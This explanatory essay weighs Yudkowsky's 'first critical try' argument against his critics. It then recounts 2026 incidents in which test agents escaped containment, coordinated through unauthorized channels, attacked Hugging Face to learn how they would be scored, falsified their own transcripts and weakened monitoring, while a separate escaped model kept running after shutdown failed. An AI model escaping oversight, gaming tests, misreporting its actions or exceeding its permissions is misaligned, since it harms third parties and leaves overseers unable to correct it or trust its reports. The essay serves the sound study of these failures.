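Another asked whether any threat of extinction would *not* count as a single attempt. The most useful reply defined a critical try as one that is itself likely to prevent further tries. An asteroid heading for Earth sets a time limit instead, since there may be time to launch a second mission if the first misses. Yudkowsky believes AI combines the two problems, because developers get one critical try and have to make it before some less careful group does.

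### What weaker systems can teach

He had set out the argument four years earlier in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*. Item 3 on its list describes several ways an AI could be dangerous enough to count as the first critical try. It might be able to design molecular machinery and have permission to build it. It might get onto the internet without permission and pay someone to mix the ingredients, or hack enough computers to build an AI smarter than itself. If people could travel back four years every time an AI destroyed the galaxies, he wrote, they would find out within a century which ideas worked. He would accept a powerful AI if its chance of killing more than a billion people was below 50 per cent.

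In later items, he explains why he expects the lessons of weaker systems to fall short. Greater intelligence opens up new options, so a problem may appear only in stronger systems, or may return after a patch, as in the fable of the smile machine. His most precise argument concerns deception. A sufficiently capable AI might deliberately act more aligned than it is. If this problem appears at about the average point, about half of all the problems of superintelligence will first appear after AIs have started hiding things. Researchers could try to produce the later problems early, in the laboratory. For this to be enough, they would have to predict every dangerous problem, reproduce each one in the right form, and find solutions that still worked in the real case.

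Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, answered Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed that alignment is unusually risky as a research problem, because scientists generally choose problems that look solvable, whereas people took up alignment because it matters, and nobody has made sure that it can be solved. But he charged Yudkowsky with conflating the claim that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, which Christiano accepted, with the claim that they can't learn anything about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. Christiano rejected the second claim and expected experiments to teach them a lot.

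Sam Marks, then a graduate student in mathematics, commented that he had privately made a similar list of disagreements. He thought that talk of a first critical try played down the value of trial and error on the other tries. He also expected AIs to attempt deception before they were good at it, which would give developers some chances to catch them and improve their methods. Joe Carlsmith later made much the same point in his essay on first critical tries, writing that developers might learn from catching AIs that attempt to take over.

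Marks and Yudkowsky could both be right about the order of events. Clumsy deception may well come first, and developers may learn to stop it. The important question is then whether the same methods also stop skilful deception or merely leave behind the AIs that are better at hiding.

### Before and After

Yudkowsky and Soares made this the centre of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its tenth chapter, *A Cursed Problem*, covers space probes, nuclear reactors and other engineering projects. It divides the future into Before, when an AI can neither kill everyone nor resist attempts to change its goals, and After, when it would succeed if it tried. The chapter also returns to rockets, which engineers can adjust very little after lift-off.

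*A Closer Look at Before and After*, a page on the book's website, uses a colleague called Bob in place of the rocket. Suppose you test whether Bob would be a safe dictator of your country by first making him the pretend dictator of your town. He behaves well, but the townspeople can still beat him up, and he has no army to send into parliament.

The page then considers the obvious improvement of convincing the AI in a laboratory that it really could take over. Developers could do this if they understood its thinking well enough to know what would convince it, but they would then be relying on a theory of how AIs think that nobody had tested in the real situation. They would need another untested theory if the AI designed successors whose minds worked differently.

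Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard who also works on safety at OpenAI, disputed the division itself in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). He argued that AI has improved continuously, at different rates in different skills, so there will be no single moment when it becomes superhuman. An AI will match the best individual hacker of 2025 before it matches the best hacking team, and the best team before the best government agency. Defenders will also be using better AI at each stage. He expected accidents to grow steadily worse long before one killed everybody, and thought that if humanity failed, it would be because it "had many shots and missed them all".

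In the book's story, an AI called Sable acquires its own goals during a 16-hour run on 200,000 chips. Barak doesn't believe that an alignment method could work one day and fail completely after a run like that. He also complains that the book describes reactors and spacecraft that failed but not the many that worked. This is a fair criticism of the analogies, because a list of disasters shows that lessons sometimes fail to carry over but not how often.

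One of the book's defenders replied that even if change is gradual, people still need to generalize from failures they can study to a failure that kills whoever would have studied it. Another participant in the discussion of *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* answered that a difference in conditions may not matter, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Arguments as abstract as Before and After don't establish whether this difference matters.

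A commenter distinguished two levels of capability. Above level X, a scheming AI can reliably hide its scheming. At a much higher level, Y, AIs can take over. Researchers can then study only schemers below X, but their methods have to work all the way up to Y. The schemers they catch may also be unrepresentative, because they were bad at hiding. If X is in fact above Y, or only just below it, Barak is probably right. If X is far below Y, as the commenter supposed, many generations of models could seem safe before one is able to take over.

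Barak doubted that AIs would behave this way. To do so, one generation would have to care only about taking over, and identify so closely with its successors that it was content to wait for a later one to act. He thought that any tendency to pursue secret goals would rise or fall gradually from model to model, and that developers could see this happening. The AI agents that broke out of their test environments in 2026 fit his prediction that developers would see serious failures well before a fatal one.

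The book's website offers less hope that such warnings will help. According to *Will there be warning shots?*, AIs may do nothing unmistakably alarming while they are still too weak to be dangerous. Each attempt to escape may be only slightly better than the last, so people get used to them. *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* adds that a warning is useless to people who don't know what to do about it, and cites OceanGate, which took paying customers to the wreck of the *Titanic* in a small submersible. The company dismissed its director of marine operations in 2018 after he raised concerns about the hull, and five people died when the vessel imploded in 2023.

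These two worries call for different remedies. If AIs give no clear warning, developers need better ways of looking inside them. If people ignore clear warnings, as OceanGate did, better experiments won't help much, and governments or company boards have to be able to stop a project. A review in Lawfare concluded that the book leaves open what will happen before the first superhuman AI, how hard alignment is, and whether a misaligned AI would win.

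### Learning anything and learning enough

Yudkowsky's 2026 post partly answered people who thought he dismissed experiments. He complained that AI companies and many safety researchers kept misunderstanding "one shot", and suggested calling it the irretrievability problem instead. A reader then collected passages from Christiano, Marks, Carlsmith and others, and argued that they had all missed Yudkowsky's point. France did learn something from the First World War, but not enough. Similarly, if Alice asks whether a gallery will sell enough paintings to cover this month's rent, Bob doesn't answer her question by saying that selling paintings brings in money.

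Others thought this unfair to the critics. One noted that item 3 of *AGI Ruin* says developers can gather information but never says it will help them align a dangerous AI, and that the later items are extremely gloomy about that. He thought Christiano had exaggerated mildly and Marks had summarized the list accurately. Another said the two sides disagreed about how much would carry over, and that nothing in the post could settle it.

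Marks then restated his own view that each level of capability carries some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe, so there will be critical tries, but people can reduce that chance substantially by working with weaker AIs beforehand. How much they reduce it depends on how long they have, how well they use the time, and how closely the weaker systems resemble the stronger ones. Besides running experiments, people could prepare by having weaker AIs do useful alignment research and by making the world harder to attack. He thought Yudkowsky was good at listing ways such preparation could fail, but seldom addressed the best reasons to expect it to work.

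Yudkowsky has shown that a critical try can exist no matter how much people learn beforehand, and his critics mostly agree. His case is weakest on how much people will learn from earlier trials, which he hasn't shown and can't establish from three historical failures.

His critics also have to explain how the earlier steps make the later ones safer. The commenter who raised Germany's plan compared gradual AI progress to the worry that a nuclear bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. Testing a bomb a tenth as powerful, then one a fifth as powerful, wouldn't show that the full-size bomb was safe. Physicists in the 1940s dealt with that fear by calculating how fast such a fire would lose heat.

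### Twenty flaws

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the amount learned. The numbers are invented, purely for illustration. Suppose an AI design starts with 20 flaws, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of being fatal at the first critical try. If earlier trials remove a fraction f of them, the chance of success is:

0.9^(20 × (1 − f))

Success is about 12 per cent likely if the trials remove none of the 20 flaws, 35 per cent if they remove half, and 81 per cent if they remove nine tenths. Developers need to remove 14 flaws before success becomes more likely than failure. Yudkowsky and his critics disagree mainly about f, the share of flaws that the trials remove.

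They may also disagree about how dangerous each remaining flaw would be, which matters just as much:

| Chance that each flaw is fatal | No flaws removed | Half removed | Nine tenths removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | 60% | 90% |
| 10% | 12% | 35% | 81% |
| 30% | 0.1% | 3% | 49% |

Yudkowsky's argument about deception implies an upper limit on f. If half the flaws can't appear until AIs can hide them, developers who fix every flaw they see still have only a 35 per cent chance in the middle row. They can do better only by predicting flaws they haven't seen. Christiano and Marks would answer that the limit is much higher, because most serious problems will show up early in some form.

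Small satellites give a rough idea of how f can grow in practice. A former aerospace engineer commenting on the post said that about half of the early cubesats, cheap satellites that universities often build, never made contact or went silent within days. The failure rate later fell to around 20 per cent, which in the terms of this calculation means that builders had removed about two thirds of the fatal flaws. The engineer mostly credited companies that launched many copies of one design, and standard parts that had already worked in orbit. These builders had learned from satellites that failed in space, under the conditions that mattered, and a critical try rules out learning from such failures.

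The calculation also assumes a single critical try. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, expects several, because each generation of AI may help build a more capable one that people also have to trust. If each try has an independent 81 per cent chance of success, the chance that all succeed is 66 per cent for two tries and 53 per cent for three. Kokotajlo puts the chance of failure on current plans at 80 or 90 per cent, largely because companies are racing one another, though he thinks governments might still agree on rules that lower that chance.

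He suggests two ways to improve the odds. Developers could remove more flaws beforehand by testing AIs in situations so realistic that the critical try is no longer the first, provided the AIs can't tell the difference. They could also monitor an AI closely and reward it for cooperating, so that any remaining flaws are less likely to be catastrophic.

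## AI agents that escaped their test environments in 2026

Kokotajlo advises testing AIs in realistic situations, which is safe only if the tests stay contained. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, running programs and deciding what to do next.

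The questions about probes, engines and ciphers apply here too. Both companies survived and could try again. It is less clear whether developers could correct the agents in time and whether their tests resembled real use.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the attack back to training runs that began in May. OpenAI had meant many of the agents in those runs to work separately and without internet access. On 12 May one agent left a note for others on an internal system they all used, and two weeks later another reached the internet. An OpenAI team noticed both kinds of activity in late May. But when the agents' heavy use knocked the system out on 4 July, the people leading the security response didn't know about the messages. They closed the route they had found and rebuilt the system, which happened to erase the messages.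 By 8 July agents had found another way onto the internet and started a new message board.

These agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can break into software. OpenAI used weaker safeguards for the test than for its products because it wanted to see what the models could do. An unreleased research model carried out most of the attack. On 11 July its agents got into Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. Over the following week, agents also took full control of a group of OpenAI's own research computers. OpenAI began to investigate only after a security alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly reported a break-in.

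OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spend six days on its premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so at most about 6 per cent used the message board.

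That small share is not very reassuring, because the agents passed on what they discovered. Suppose, for illustration, that one agent in 10,000 can find a way round a restriction by itself. A batch of 20,000 then has an 86 per cent chance of containing at least one such agent. If that agent can tell the others, they can get round the restriction too.

The attack wound down on 12 July after many of the agents' runs ended. METR could not find out why so many ended together. OpenAI did not yet know about the attack.

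### What the agents were trying to do

METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym would score them, rather than to steal the answers. Many had been given impossible tasks, which were in the test by accident. Within hours the agents had worked out the correct answers by cheating, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's scorer didn't check this, so the agents could have passed without the attack by submitting the answers they already had.

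Impossible tasks played a large part in the incident. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. OpenAI found that these 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Developers could remove impossible tasks from the test or reward agents for reporting that a task can't be done. Removing them would make the test safer but might hide the problem, since people will give agents impossible tasks in ordinary work.

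Some agents recognized that they were going too far. One described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" and possibly risky, but went back to trying to solve its task. Others risked failing their own tasks to learn something useful to the group. According to Fortune (2026), Redwood Research called the behaviour score-seeking rather than part of a longer-term scheme.

This is fairly good evidence that the agents were not plotting to seize power. It is less reassuring about what a more capable system might do, because a trivial aim was enough to make hundreds of agents attack a company unrelated to their task.

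The investigators also had to rely heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, the agents under investigation had falsified small parts of the record of their own actions. These falsifications were meant to fool the scorer, but investigators depend on the same records.

### The pauses and the repairs

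OpenAI locked away the research model and temporarily stopped research in which its models could run code or reach the internet. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI was responding both to the attack and to early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be able to carry out extremely dangerous cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company presented the measures as part of a broader tightening of standards.

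OpenAI extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing in which its stronger models used tools. It estimated that the monitoring took about 20 per cent as much computing power as running the models. Staff are supposed to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting its main safety document, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical.

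Another model escaped on 20 September. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the research model was supposed to be offline but contacted an outside chatbot for help with a research question. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

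Like Voyager 1's engineers, OpenAI's engineers needed a way to see a fault and a way to act on it. In July, they did not see the fault until 11 days after the agents got back onto the internet. In September, they saw the fault about a thousand times faster, but their means of acting on it failed. In October, OpenAI also described agents that had weakened its safety monitoring, which is a fault in the system for detecting and correcting faults.

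OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It decided not to resume training the model that had escaped, and planned a new training run with more alignment training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the system it has used since then. The company trains its most capable models without live internet access, as *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) had reported in October. Staff must review a model before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release.

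OpenAI also built a central system for halting models. OpenAI's *Control Room* says that the system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and that output also stops if the system breaks down. Stopping on failure avoids the weakness that ended Viking 1, which kept running after it could no longer receive commands. But the 35 seconds start only when a person or program decides to intervene. In July, nobody made that decision for 11 days, so a faster switch would have made little difference.

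OpenAI tested its new barriers by having its strongest models attack them, much as Rocketdyne tested the F-1 engine by setting off bombs inside it. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the attacking models found new routes to the internet and communication between isolated tasks, among other things. Using AI this way is sensible, since AI had already found the weakness in HAWK that human reviewers missed. But these tests can't rule out a route that a later, more capable model would find.

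OpenAI also hopes to write safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about how risky a system is, as aviation and nuclear power already do. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* gives some early guidelines but calls safety cases an aspiration. It says making them as rigorous for AI will be hard because each new level of capability brings new complexity. The Mars Observer team faced a smaller version of this problem when it relied on valves with a good record in different conditions.

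OpenAI was learning from its failures, although the repair of 5 July lasted about three days and the August measures didn't prevent the September escape. In July, 700 agents had broken into another company, while in September one model asked a chatbot for help and OpenAI knew about it in minutes. Two incidents are too few to establish a trend, but they are what we would expect if the repairs were helping.

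OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner. NASA's navigators had made a similar mistake with Mars Climate Orbiter.

OpenAI's failures also harmed outsiders such as Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part in a test, whereas an exploding F-1 engine damaged Rocketdyne's own equipment.

### Models that mistook the real world for a test

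Anthropic's agents also reached the internet from a test environment in 2026, and TechSpot reports that they hacked three organizations. Anthropic said that its model Mythos 5 initially believed it was in a simulation and kept believing this after seeing evidence that it was on the live internet. The company called this "motivated reasoning", Fortune reported. Despite these incidents, Anthropic argued in August that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios.

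Something similar happened at Irregular, a company that tests OpenAI's models. OpenAI says the testers told its models they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the test connected. In one exercise, the fictional target also had the same name as a real internet domain.

Mythos 5 took the real world for a test and behaved worse, whereas researchers usually worry that a model will recognize a test and behave better than it would in real use. Either way, a model's behaviour in a test is a poor guide to what it will do elsewhere if it treats the two differently. Mythos 5 might have behaved better if it had accepted that its targets were real. That doesn't explain what the agents at OpenAI did, since some of them noted that Hugging Face was an outside company and joined the attack anyway.

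One remedy is to build tests from failures in use. After a model designed to work for long periods caused trouble inside OpenAI, the company stopped using it internally, rebuilt the safeguards and wrote new tests based on the incidents. The old approval system checked one action at a time, so the model could reach a forbidden result through a series of steps that each looked acceptable. The new monitoring checks the whole sequence. NASA's assessment team asked for much the same thing in 2000, when it told engineers to test spacecraft as they would fly them.

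### Whether good behaviour carries over

Better tests and barriers help developers catch misbehaviour, while alignment training is meant to prevent it. Researchers have begun to measure how far the effects of that training transfer to situations unlike those used in it.

In May 2026 Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic published *Teaching Claude Why*, which describes experiments on older versions of the company's model Claude. They trained the model in different ways and then tested it on fictional dilemmas in which it could misbehave. Training one version to advise people facing ethical dilemmas cut its misbehaviour to about zero, even though in the test the model itself had to decide how to act. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs, or on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why), also helped.

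The researchers also trained the model directly on cases that resembled the test. Its test score improved, but it did no better on separate audits of its behaviour, so anyone looking only at the test would have thought the training worked.

The result is encouraging because the training that transferred was so different from the test. It suggests that explaining the reasons for good behaviour can teach a model something more general than a list of correct answers can. The experiment used older models and fictional dilemmas, so it can't show that the effect would hold after a large increase in capability. Researchers discovered the failed transfer by running a second check, which they might not be able to do after a first critical try.

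Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, gave a more pessimistic summary in December. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible because Kutasov and colleagues found some methods that transferred and one that didn't, while Lindsey was describing how alignment training usually turns out.

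In the Hugging Face case, bad behavior learned in one setting seems to have carried over easily to others. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that complicated cheating had become more common as the run went on. The training had rewarded this cheating, which may have made the model more likely to cheat in the cybersecurity test. Unauthorized messages between agents had also increased. OpenAI thinks this began with training that deliberately taught agents to work together, and that agents without permission to communicate then found ways to do so too.

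These explanations are plausible, but they are weaker evidence than the results in *Teaching Claude Why*, because OpenAI reconstructed the causes afterwards instead of comparing models with different training. METR has proposed a more thorough inquiry, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Outside researchers would investigate whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address those causes. If the remedies don't, cutting off internet access will contain the model without improving its behaviour.

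### Ten years after the Stanford talk

Several features of the attack match what Yudkowsky described in 2016. One of his examples was a robot whose only goal is to fill a cauldron. It never has a reason to stop, because a 99.99 per cent chance of a full cauldron scores better than a 99.9 per cent chance. The agents in ExploitGym had correct answers for days but kept attacking Hugging Face to make sure they would pass.

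He also argued that different goals lead to similar early steps. Travellers to Toronto and Tokyo both start by taking a car to the airport, and AIs with very different aims would all start by acquiring resources. On the message board, agents with different tasks sought access and passwords that would be useful to all of them. When OpenAI closed one route to the internet, the agents found another, as the smile machine did when its programmers banned heroin.

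Engineers have long known about the underlying fault. OpenAI recalls a game-playing program from about a decade ago that was supposed to win a boat race but learned to collect the same bonus targets repeatedly and never finished the course. Companies have invested heavily in finding and fixing such tricks, but ten years of trial and error have not eliminated them, and the consequences have become more serious, including a break-in at a real company.

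Yudkowsky's fable was also wrong about how capability would arrive. Its smile machine became dangerous in one leap, whereas real capability arrived over years, through many models that the public could use. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, ChatGPT in 2022 and GPT-4 in 2023, and researchers could study each one before the next appeared. AlphaFold 2 showed that protein folding did not require such a leap either.

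The agents of 2026 also differed from the smile machine, which kept its plans to itself, in that they wrote their plans down, both in messages to one another and in the step-by-step reasoning that models produce as they work. Investigators could therefore read why the agents acted as they did, which is a great advantage in learning from a failure. This advantage may not last, because agents had already started looking for ways to alter their transcripts.

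The talk was more accurate about how an AI would misbehave than about how it would become capable of misbehaving. AI progress was slower and more public than in the fable, which gave developers a chance to fix problems between failures. The fable's programmers lost that chance at the end, and how much it helps real developers depends on how long it lasts.

### How much time is left for repairs

In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the acceleration probably came from AI helping with the research. METR had access to internal data, but before publication Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily check the estimate.

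OpenAI took four months to get from the 19 July alert to the system it described in November. If its models were also improving twice as fast as before, they would have gained as much in those four months as they used to gain in eight. To keep up, developers would have to learn from each failure in half the time, but METR thinks a full investigation of one serious incident could take weeks or months.

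The estimate covers only one company, and AI improves most easily on well-specified tasks. Faster research could also speed up work on safety, and OpenAI is counting on this. Its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* names building an automated AI researcher and "iterating with it on the alignment problem" as one of the company's main goals. A researcher that could run a year's worth of experiments in a month would give developers many more earlier trials. But they would need to know that it wasn't cheating on the experiments, as the agents in ExploitGym tried to cheat on their test.

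OpenAI called the July attack a "warning shot". One of the outside investigators agreed and wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that it might be the last one people get.
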